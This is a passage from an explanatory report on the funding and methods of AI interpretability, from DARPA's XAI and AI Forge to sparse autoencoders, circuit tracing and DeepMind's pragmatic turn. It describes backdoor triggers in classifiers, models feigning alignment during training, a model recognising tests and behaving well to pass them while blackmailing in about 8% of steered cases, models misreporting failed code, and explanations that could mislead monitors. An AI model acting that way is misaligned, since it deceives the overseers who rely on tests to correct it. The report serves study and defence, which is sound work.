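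Differences in how easy explanations are to check may partly reconcile this with Turek's report that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. When a maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people without them. This advantage shrank when the explanation took a lot of effort to follow.

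A person can easily check a route through a maze by tracing it with a finger, but a paragraph that defends the wrong answer to a law school question may be as hard to refute as the question was to answer. This difference would also explain DARPA's finding about difficulty and the poor results of heat maps in medicine, where a clinician has no quick way to check what a highlighted patch means.

Language models are a hard case for the same reason, since their explanations read well and take work to verify. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people a model's responses to questions with definite answers. Only some responses included supporting details. These details made people rely more on both correct and incorrect responses. People relied less on incorrect responses when these cited sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.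 The effect of contradictions is only modestly reassuring, because people would lose this clue if a model wrote more consistent explanations for its wrong answers.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra words made the answers no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence in its answer, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

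That last result suggests that explanations can help without the reader having to check an argument. The explanation helped because it faithfully reported the model's internal confidence score. But this works only as far as the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, so it doesn't help when the model is confident but wrong.

### What the programme paid for inside the model

DARPA focused on users, but its money also went to people who studied the insides of neural networks. One of their methods was network dissection, which Bau and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2017. Class Central's outline of a talk on the programme, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists network dissection among the topics.

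Researchers use the method to find the meaning of individual units, the small components of a network. They start with a large set of images in which people have already labelled each region as tree, lamp, snow and so on. They run the images through the network and note where in each one a given unit responds most strongly. If those places overlap closely with the regions labelled "tree", the researchers call the unit a tree detector.

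An overlap shows only a correlation between the unit and trees. In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020), which the DARPA programme helped to fund, Bau and colleagues tested the effect of units by switching them off. In a network that recognises types of scene, they removed the 20 units, out of 512 in one layer, that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. The network could then hardly tell a ski resort from anything else, but its accuracy across all types of scene barely changed. The most important of these units included detectors for snow and mountain tops. The experiment tested a causal claim about what happens inside a network, without asking users whether the explanation was clear.

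The programme's methods could also find sabotage. Someone who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor in an image classifier. The classifier then works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in an image and makes it give a wrong answer. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. A team at Carnegie Mellon University worked on the problem with TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA.

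The team's tool, as Turek's slides describe it, alters images until the classifier changes its answer. In a poisoned classifier, these alterations tend to resemble the trigger. A person looks through them for a suspicious patch or colour, pastes it onto other images and sees whether the classifier fails on those too. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than automated detectors alone. The team also found that a rough imitation of the trigger was enough to set off the backdoor, so people other than the original attacker could exploit it. Turek recommends having automated systems sort the suspects and people make the final decision.

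Another technique, Berkeley's "guided zoom", involves no user. It checks whether a classifier based its answer on the same kind of visual evidence it used for that class in training, and corrects the answer if not. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. DARPA had left developers out in 2016, but by 2021 Turek's list of people who need explanations included developers, who use them to modify a system, as well as regulators.

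The programme was broader than its original focus on users, but its managers don't seem to have worried much about AI systems that pursue aims of their own. In the retrospective, Gunning and colleagues observe that "the AI apocalypse has faded" as a concern. A single phrase doesn't establish the programme's policy, and many AI researchers would have agreed with it in 2021. But it fits the failures that DARPA had asked teams to prepare for, which were false alarms, drifting data and unfamiliar missions. Even the researchers who worked on backdoors assumed that any hidden behaviour came from a human attacker.

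### AI Forge

On 1 June 2026 DARPA and NSF, the US National Science Foundation, launched AI Forge. It funds university research on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack, three subjects named in the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan. DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), argues that many AI problems that matter for national security get too little attention because solving them has no immediate commercial use. The programme manager's slides, *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), say that the market "will not solve this organically".

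DARPA wrote its 2016 call around an analyst and a drone operator. It drew up the new research agenda with the companies that make the most advanced models. Eight of them attended a workshop in January 2026 with chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and together they agreed on the agenda's challenges. The companies also have seats on a scientific advisory board and are expected to supply computing power and credits for using their models.

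This arrangement gives university researchers resources that they could rarely afford. It also gives companies a say in which questions about their products get public money. DARPA tells companies that by taking part they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Their influence could be useful, since they know more than anyone about where their models fail. But a company might be less keen on a method that would embarrass it. Credits for using a model also don't by themselves give a researcher access to its internal workings.

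DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes several awards a year, each giving a project $750,000 to $3 million or more for up to a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's website, gives a limit of $1.5 million for the first round, not counting computing costs. In the earlier programme, Charles River Analytics had nearly $8 million over four years, so the yearly sums are similar, but teams now have much less time. Oregon State's researchers needed three attempts to develop their review procedure, and a one-year award might have ended with the first. Universities can apply again, though, when DARPA revises the challenges, about every six months.

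Many universities responded. DARPA received nearly 130 replies, and GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions. The programme also has supporters among people who work on alignment. Some of them reposted Marge's launch letter on the forum LessWrong as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, and called the project a crucial step towards getting alignment research used in government and military systems.

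### From trust to causes

In 2016 DARPA wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The research agenda for its new programme, *AI Forge*, calls for operators to be able to "accurately predict, explain, and audit model behavior". It criticises many existing methods for offering only correlations of the form "this feature mattered". DARPA now wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision, how they will behave under stress, and how they change while the system is running.

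Suppose a drone's network has a unit that responds to flat ground and is active whenever the drone approves a landing site. An explanation that mentions flat ground would satisfy many users, but it might be wrong, because the drone might rely instead on the short grass that usually covers flat ground. An engineer can test this by switching the unit off, as Bau's group did with its ski resort detectors, and checking whether the drone still approves the same sites. If it does, flat ground wasn't the reason, or wasn't the only one. This kind of test is harder in large language models, because one unit may help represent many unrelated concepts.

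DARPA has also become warier of explanations that only sound plausible. In 2016 it suggested that teams might generate plausible rationales for a system's behaviour. In its new agenda, DARPA wants software to write explanations automatically, because experts can't analyse every model by hand, but it warns that this could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and dangerous over-trust. It therefore asks for continuous checks on the explanations, so that they don't become "a vector for deception". The experiments with language models suggest that the warning is justified.

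The systems have also changed. An agent built on a language model sets goals, makes plans, uses software tools and updates its own memory, so an operator may need to know why it took a series of actions. When a monitor detects that an agent is not doing what its operators intended, DARPA wants tools that produce testable hypotheses about the cause, possibly tracing it to a particular part of the training. This request is much closer to addressing the case the 2016 call left out, in which training gives a system the wrong aim.

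In another challenge, DARPA asks researchers to find the causes of failures that emerge only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals. This restriction is realistic for an agency that rents a model from a company. But it makes the demand for internal mechanisms harder to meet, because records of behaviour often fit more than one account of what happened inside the model. Researchers who can rerun an agent with one earlier event changed could still establish which event led to the failure, even if they couldn't explain how.

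The fifth challenge in the interpretability group is about how people can check scientific results from AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own, which has little to do with explaining models. A second set of challenges, which followed within months, moves this problem to a new group on assurance. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists the two that remain under interpretability as "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". Together they concern whether anyone can detect a failure early enough to act, work out its cause and find a way to correct it. In 2016, teams got only extra credit for helping users correct errors.

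DARPA still expects this kind of research to speed up the adoption of AI by companies and federal agencies, much as it told Congress in the XAI years that explanations would make people confident enough to deploy AI. But researchers now have to show something different. The new agenda calls for rigorous benchmarks based on military and intelligence work, and none of its interpretability challenges involves measuring whether users find an explanation satisfying. The agenda doesn't yet specify what those benchmarks will contain, and a team could still meet a badly chosen one with an explanation that is wrong about the model.

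## Explanation as mechanism: what AI labs and philanthropies have paid for

In 2026, DARPA asked universities to find the internal mechanisms behind a model's decisions. AI companies had already been paying their own staff to look for them for about a decade. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, explains a neural network by finding the internal parts and steps that produce its behaviour. Chris Olah, who coined the term, described what he wanted to know in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*: "How do these systems accomplish these tasks? What's going on inside of them?"

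These explanations are for other researchers. A doctor or someone refused a loan would get very little from a diagram of activity patterns inside a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. An explanation can meet this definition even if it is tedious to read.

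### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

Olah began this research at Google, continued it at OpenAI and then left to help found Anthropic, according to Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worked at all three companies. He recalls that Olah was unusual in seriously trying to understand everything a network does, when most people thought this was impossible. He doesn't say why Google paid for the research.

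The early work was on networks that classify images. Researchers found single neurons that responded to recognisable things, such as cars or wheels, and worked out how these neurons were connected. One car detector, for example, took input from neurons that detected wheels in the area beneath the car.

Olah's group at OpenAI published a series of such findings, the Circuits thread, between March 2020 and April 2021. The group's stated aim was to use the weights connecting neurons to understand how the neurons work. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, the heat maps that then dominated research on explaining image models. Researchers were increasingly sceptical of those maps.

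Anthropic made interpretability central from the start and turned to language models in 2021. Its researchers compared their task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. One of the first mechanisms they found continues repeated patterns. Given A B A B A, some components locate an earlier A and others retrieve what came after it, so the model predicts B.

Olah set out the safety case in a text for a philanthropy's call for proposals (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021). He divided safety problems into those developers can anticipate, and therefore test for, and those nobody thinks of. In the extreme case, a model behaves well during training because it understands that it is being trained, then pursues different goals afterwards. Software engineers catch many unexpected faults by reading code. Olah hoped auditors could do the same with neural networks if researchers could translate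 the weights into algorithms people understand.

He had some evidence that it could work. Researchers had examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and found neurons related to religion, pregnancy, mental health and many other personal traits. One neuron for LGBT themes made the phrase "I feel accepted" more likely. Most research on bias looked at a few categories such as race and gender, so a standard test might have missed this. But researchers had explained only about 30% of the neurons in the best-understood network, an image classifier, and the largest circuit they had worked out contained about 50,000 weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a language model.

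### Why one neuron can carry many concepts

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: take the network apart, describe what each part does, and test the description. Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but Anthropic's researchers found that most neurons in language models responded to unrelated words and concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons make an audit much harder. In Olah's example, an auditor who finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron has probably found a bias. But if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, she can't tell what the connection means.

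The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across several neurons. These patterns are internal features, unrelated to the input variables of a credit model, which many researchers also call features.

Suppose a network has only two neurons but has to keep track of whether a text mentions bridges, rabbits or taxes. It could use these patterns:

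- bridges: (1, 0)
- rabbits: (−0.5, 0.87)
- taxes: (−0.5, −0.87)

On a graph, these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. If a text mentions two of the concepts, the network adds their patterns together. To read off a concept, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the concept's pattern, adds the results and replaces any negative total with zero.

| Text mentions | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for bridges | Reading for rabbits | Reading for taxes |
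|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rabbits | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bridges and rabbits | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two neurons can represent three concepts if only one concept appears at a time. When two appear together, the network still identifies the right ones, but at half strength. When all three do, their patterns cancel out and the network detects nothing. How much this matters depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, only about three texts in 10,000 mention more than one. If each instead appears in half of all texts, half of the texts mention more than one, and the scheme is useless.

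The patterns that make the network understandable are in combinations of neurons. Anyone who inspected only neuron 1 would see it respond to bridges, rabbits and taxes, and might conclude that the network was incomprehensible.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn schemes like this without anyone designing them. They trained networks to pass a list of values *x*, one for each concept, through a narrower layer *h* and recover the list on the other side:

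$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

The columns of *W* are the concepts' patterns, *b* is an adjustment the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, giving more weight to more important concepts.

One experiment tested how a model represents 20 concepts in a layer of five numbers. A version without the ReLU step represented only five concepts and ignored the rest. The version with ReLU did the same when concepts were common. As they became rarer, it represented more of them, at first by storing them in pairs with opposite patterns. A later analysis, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), shows that when two rare concepts are stored on top of each other, a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, but any linear method misses at least half of the variation in each.

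The experiment shows that superposition can happen, and under what conditions. Applying this result to a real language model requires further assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists three: most concepts in the world are rare, concepts greatly outnumber neurons, and some concepts matter more than others. All three are reasonable for text, where any one concept, such as bridges or taxes, is absent from most sentences.

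### How a sparse autoencoder separates the concepts

In a real model, researchers see the neurons' activity but know neither the concepts nor their patterns. Anthropic's researchers, and others working in parallel, looked for both with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large set. In its basic form it works like this:

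$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

Here *h* is the model's activity, *f* lists how strongly each feature is active, and ĥ is the activity the SAE rebuilds from those features. The columns of *W<sub>d</sub>* are the features' patterns. Researchers fix the length of each pattern, because otherwise training could shrink the numbers in *f* and enlarge the patterns to compensate. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises feature activity, with weight λ.

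The second term pushes an SAE towards the hidden concepts. Suppose a text mentions rabbits, so the activity is (−0.5, 0.87), and λ is 0.1. An SAE whose features matched single neurons would need two features, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, and the penalty would be 0.137. An SAE with a feature that pointed in the rabbit direction would need only that one, at strength 1, and the penalty would be 0.1. Over many texts, training therefore favours a separate feature for rabbits.

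The penalty also biases the SAE's readings downwards. A reading of 0.95 for rabbits instead of 1 can slightly lower the total loss, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error in rebuilding. A larger λ gives fewer active features, which are easier to read, but a less accurate copy of the model's activity.

The loss doesn't specify what a feature means, so a person or another AI system has to look at the texts that activate it and propose a label. Anthropic labelled one feature "genres of music that express discontent" and another as literal or figurative hesitation. The company found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

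Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Like switching off the ski resort detectors, this is better evidence that a label is right than a list of matching examples.

Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, listed several serious faults of SAEs in its *TAIS RFP* (2025). The part of the activity that an SAE fails to rebuild seems to matter to the model's performance, and improvements to SAEs haven't eliminated it. The sparsity penalty may favour very narrow features over the more general ones that the model uses. Some information, such as a word's position in the text, isn't sparse, because a model may need it for every word. An SAE can represent a concept only as a fixed direction, but some networks represent information in more complicated ways.

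### Tracing a circuit and checking it

Researchers look for circuits, groups of connected features that together carry out a task, because a list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, developed a way to trace how a model's features lead to its output for a single prompt. They first train a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the model's neurons pass on to later layers, using sparse features in place of the neurons. They then run the prompt, record which features are active, and calculate how much each one contributed to later features and to the next word. They draw the results as a network of arrows called an attribution graph. They tested the method on a small language model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling to customers at the time.

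When asked in one prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered Austin. It could have reached that answer in at least two ways. It might have memorised Austin as the answer to questions like this about Dallas, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

The graph indicated that the model worked the second way. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. To see this, researchers had to simplify the graph by manually grouping several Texas-related features into one node.

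The circuit was still only a hypothesis, partly because the graph describes the imitation rather than Claude itself. The researchers tested such hypotheses by suppressing, activating or swapping features inside the original model, according to a review of the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Anthropic reports that when they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered Sacramento. If the Texas features had played no part in the answer, the swap should have changed nothing.

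The test is strong evidence that the Texas step matters, but it doesn't rule out that Claude also uses a weaker, memorised route from Dallas to Austin. The graph also covers only this prompt. To claim that Claude generally answers such questions in two steps, researchers need to find the same circuit on many other prompts. By April 2025 they had found only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

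Unlike the user studies in hospitals and DARPA's first programme, this test can expose a wrong account of the mechanism, however persuasive it is.

Interventions also help researchers discover methods they wouldn't have guessed a network was using. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network trained on addition that wraps around, as on a clock. People would solve such sums by counting or carrying, but the network used a Fourier transform, which converts numbers into waves. Researchers understood this only after examining the network's internal workings.

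### Why a company would pay for this

Amodei's main public reason is safety. A developer can't rule out deception by questioning a model, since a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. Evidence from inside the model might show whether it is deceptive. Amodei adds that developers should be very hesitant to train models directly on the results of interpretability tools. Such training could teach a model to produce safe-looking results without becoming safe, and the developer would lose its independent check.

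He also wants to use the tools for debugging. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic deliberately trained a flaw into a model, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some of them with interpretability tools. In the long run, he wants something like a medical scan that finds a wide range of faults before a company releases a model. In 2025, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

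Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage" commercially, especially in industries that value explanations. He says the inability to see inside models is a legal barrier that keeps them out of mortgage lending. Research on circuits wouldn't remove that barrier by itself, because someone would still need to turn millions of features into a reason like "length of residence" and show that the reason was accurate.

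Product control is a partly documented reason for funding this research. Amodei hopes that looking inside models will let developers block jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions) and limit how badly a model can go wrong. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment shows that developers can change a model's behaviour through its features. Anthropic may have paid for the research partly to offer customers this kind of control, but this is an inference.

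The evidence on recruitment and reputation is also indirect. Amodei ends an appeal for more scientists to enter the field by advertising jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote a professor who finds that people about to start a PhD are most excited about mechanistic interpretability, so a company known for it can probably hire them more easily. Amodei also wants governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, so that the public can see which companies are behaving more responsibly. Anthropic would probably do well in that comparison. None of this proves that the company funds the research for these benefits, but its managers have very likely noticed them.

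### What the philanthropies asked for

Olah wrote his 2021 text for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, published that October, invited proposals for up to $1 million over two years in four areas, including interpretability. Olah had just helped to start an AI company when he wrote the description of what outside researchers should study, although the philanthropy made the grants and said it was open to other approaches.

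The first awards came in April 2022. Open Philanthropy eventually put the total at $15.7 million across all areas, and five of the 23 recipients it names worked on interpretability. One was David Bau, whose network dissection research DARPA had also supported. Open Philanthropy later gave him another $562,128 over two years to study language models. It also gave $737,000 for research led by Atticus Geiger, along with teaching materials and a mentoring programme.

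By 2025 Open Philanthropy was asking for more practical research. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of AI safety research, with grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Its main worry was that AI systems might pursue goals that nobody gave them. Seven of the areas concerned making models more transparent, but it marked only one of these as a favourite, which was using knowledge of a model's internals for realistic tasks. It observed that interpretability had seldom outperformed black-box methods. For research on finding features, it asked for alternatives to SAEs, which were already the most widely studied approach.

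Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, went further in its 2026 call for proposals on deceptive behaviour. The call excludes work on improving SAEs that doesn't test whether the improvement helps to monitor or steer a model. It also excludes general tools for auditing AI unless the applicant connects them to deception. A wider call from the same foundation, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another.

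The foundation's contest puts the same demand into practice. Under the rules in Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026), red teams collect examples of language models lying, and blue teams build general detectors without seeing those examples first. Meanwhile, blue teams can develop their detectors on an existing set of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. Each red team that met the requirements would receive $25,000, plus up to $2,000 for computing. The organisers published the call on 9 March 2026 and planned the blue teams' round for late summer.

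The contest is meant to measure how much access to a model's weights and activity improves lie detection, compared with black-box methods alone. This is a good question for a funder to ask, because the answer could be that interpretability adds nothing. The organisers say a model lies if it states something it believes to be false, and they infer its beliefs from the answers it gives consistently when it has no direct pressure to lie. A model that reports its code is working after seeing the tests fail would count as lying. But if a model gave the same false answer in every setting, this method would treat the answer as its honest belief. The contest can therefore only show whether detectors catch lies that a model stops telling when it isn't under pressure.

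Published figures for philanthropic spending mostly cover AI safety as a whole. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates from public records that in 2025 Coefficient Giving granted $400 million for AI safety, including policy work, and Schmidt Sciences granted $10 million. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team granted more than $150 million that year, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page advertising a fellowship there. It is unclear how much of this money went to interpretability.

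### Two communities and one word

The companies and philanthropies had earlier research to build on. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had published analyses of the insides of language networks since at least 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how this community studied single neurons, trained probes to detect grammatical information in a network's activity, and argued about whether a correlation was enough to show that the network used that information. Its workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and quickly became popular.

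The mechanistic community came from research on images, where its approach was new. When it turned to language models in 2021, it began working on much the same problems as the NLP researchers, often without knowing about their work. Many of its members came from outside the field, drawn by the argument that AI could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding it might help. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, where NLP researchers seldom looked. When the two groups met, NLP researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing their methods.

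One example is activation patching, in which researchers copy activity from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. It's closely related to the Texas and California swap. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The guide also classed the 2022 paper as not mechanistic, even though it classed the technique as mechanistic.

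Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. The strictest covers only research that establishes cause and effect inside a network. A looser one covers any study of a network's internals. The word can also mean work by members of the mechanistic community, whatever their methods, or all research on interpreting AI models. The swap test on Claude fits the strictest meaning, while a list of SAE features that nobody has tested by intervention fits only the looser ones.

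They think money helped the word spread. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and students were asking to work on it. NLP researchers began to use the label for what they already did. This account is plausible, and both writers know the field well, but they work in the academic world that felt overlooked, and they didn't count how many researchers changed their vocabulary or ask them why.

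Amodei, on the other side of the same split, finds it bizarre that mechanistic interpretability meets resistance in universities. He mentions reports that a major conference rejected a popular workshop, apparently on a pretext.

The difference in vocabulary makes research on mechanistic interpretability easy to undercount. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched a large database of academic papers and found 960 from 2024 under "interpretable machine learning", but only 23 under "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning". They point out that the second search misses forum posts and papers that don't use the term.

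### Worries about companies' influence

Sharkey and colleagues write that private companies greatly influence interpretability research. They credit industry with significant advances but warn that companies publish selectively, often have financial conflicts of interest and may disclose little about their work. As a result, the research might serve corporate interests at the expense of safety.

The review's warning carries some weight because several of the researchers who wrote it worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Schmidt Sciences paid for the review, so it wasn't free of funders' influence either. The review gives no example of a company suppressing an unwelcome result, though selective publication is hard to see from outside.

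In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the UK's House of Lords that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the black-box problem, and used this to argue against regulation. Sharkey and colleagues call the claim false and give it as an example of someone misusing the research. Even in 2025, they wrote, interpretability had produced few tools that made the most advanced systems safer in the real world.

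Companies can also influence the field without hiding or exaggerating anything. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often determines what everyone else studies. After the company published promising results with SAEs in 2023, many other groups published SAE papers, although NLP researchers had been studying sparse representations for years. Some of this was ordinary scientific excitement about a method that seemed to work. In 2025, Open Philanthropy was offering grants to people who would try other approaches.

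## Why labs moved from full understanding to monitoring and investigation

Google DeepMind also had a team that hoped to reverse engineer neural networks completely, and it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. By December 2025 the team had dropped the goal of complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team was disappointed by its own and others' progress and thought it could do more good by working on narrower problems that matter for safety. A year later Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change.

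### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

DeepMind's researchers took up SAEs hoping to make any activity inside a model readable. At first they judged an SAE by how accurately it rebuilt the activity from a given number of active features, and they found designs that scored better. But a perfect copy seemed unattainable, and nobody could say how accurate an imperfect one had to be to be useful. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, admits in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that he didn't learn much in the first half of 2024. Doshi-Velez and Kim had advised in 2017 that researchers should validate a formal proxy before relying on it, but the DeepMind team relied on its score before validating it.

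The researchers learned more once they gave SAEs a job. One job was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The competitor was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s=w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+w_nh_n+b$$

The probe flags the prompt if *s* is above zero. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* from examples labelled harmful or harmless. The SAE version applies the same formula to a small number of SAE features instead of the raw activity *h*.

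The team expected the SAE version to hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. An ordinary probe might learn an accident of its training examples, such as harmful prompts being longer, while a detector built on a few readable features should stick to the concept itself. This prediction was mostly wrong, and the ordinary probe did better. SAEs also gave poor results when researchers used them to remove knowledge from a model. Google DeepMind mentions one counterexample, a detector of personal information by Nguyen and colleagues. SAE features seemed to help there, but they still did worse than the alternative on English-only data.

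One likely reason is that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) never rebuilds all of a model's activity, while a probe that reads the activity directly can use what the SAE leaves out.

SAEs were more useful to researchers who didn't yet know what they were looking for. In one project, people studying why models invent facts came across features that seemed to be active only when the model knew something about the person or thing in the question. By turning these features up or down, they could make the model invent an answer, or say "I don't know" to an easy question. DeepMind still thinks SAEs are good for this kind of discovery, but it cut back its research on them because the benefits didn't seem to justify the effort the field was putting in.

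### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. These tests put a model in an invented situation where it could do something harmful, such as blackmail someone, and measure how often it does. Google DeepMind recounts that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But Sonnet 4.5 had also become much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. This evaluation awareness made the perfect score almost meaningless.

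A team led by Jack Lindsey tried to stop the model from noticing the tests. It used a method called steering, which starts with two prompts, one along the lines of "you're in a test" and the other "you are talking to a real user". Researchers record the model's activity on each and subtract the second from the first. They treat the difference, called a steering vector, as the model's internal sign of a test, and subtract it from the model's activity while the model takes the actual tests. A real model has thousands of numbers where this invented example has three:

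| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity on "you're in a test" | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Activity on "you are talking to a real user" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Difference (the steering vector) | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Activity during an alignment test | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| The same activity after steering | 6 | 0 | 2 |

With its evaluation awareness partly suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

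This result could mislead because steering also lowered the third number in the example, from 3 to 2. If that number reflects caution, the steered model may misbehave because it is less cautious, not because it thinks the situation is real. Google DeepMind raises a similar possibility but doesn't believe it explains the result. It also reports that several other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone, which makes the question harder to settle. Those vectors may have suppressed only the remark and not the recognition, or the vector that worked may have done something extra. The test situations are also contrived, so the 8% isn't an estimate of how Claude treats customers.

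Even so, Anthropic found out before release that its tests had stopped working, and it had a partial repair. The repair needed one pair of prompts and a subtraction, and nobody had to understand how the model recognised a test. SAEs did no better, although Google DeepMind's researchers would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. Google DeepMind doesn't count the project as interpretability in the strict sense, because it mainly produced a way to control the model rather than an explanation of it.

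For its later audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a tool that does produce explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool, which uses two copies of a language model. One turns the audited model's activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate rebuilding. In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

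These descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but the training doesn't directly reward them for being true. In principle, the two copies could develop wording that works well as a code between them but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods. Those checks matter most, because DARPA's AI Forge agenda warns that fluent text about a model's thoughts could become a means of deception.

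### Problems that can prove a method wrong

Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead, because he sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Besides the difficulties with SAEs, when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. Modern agents also write long chains of reasoning, choose words partly at random and use software tools, so a tracing method that explains the next word explains only a tiny part of what they do.

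Google DeepMind proposes a different way to choose research. A team first picks a stepping-stone goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. It then looks for a "proxy task", which researchers can try, and can fail, on today's models. Examples include suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 and extracting a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. Success on a good proxy task should convince a sceptical researcher that the larger goal is closer.

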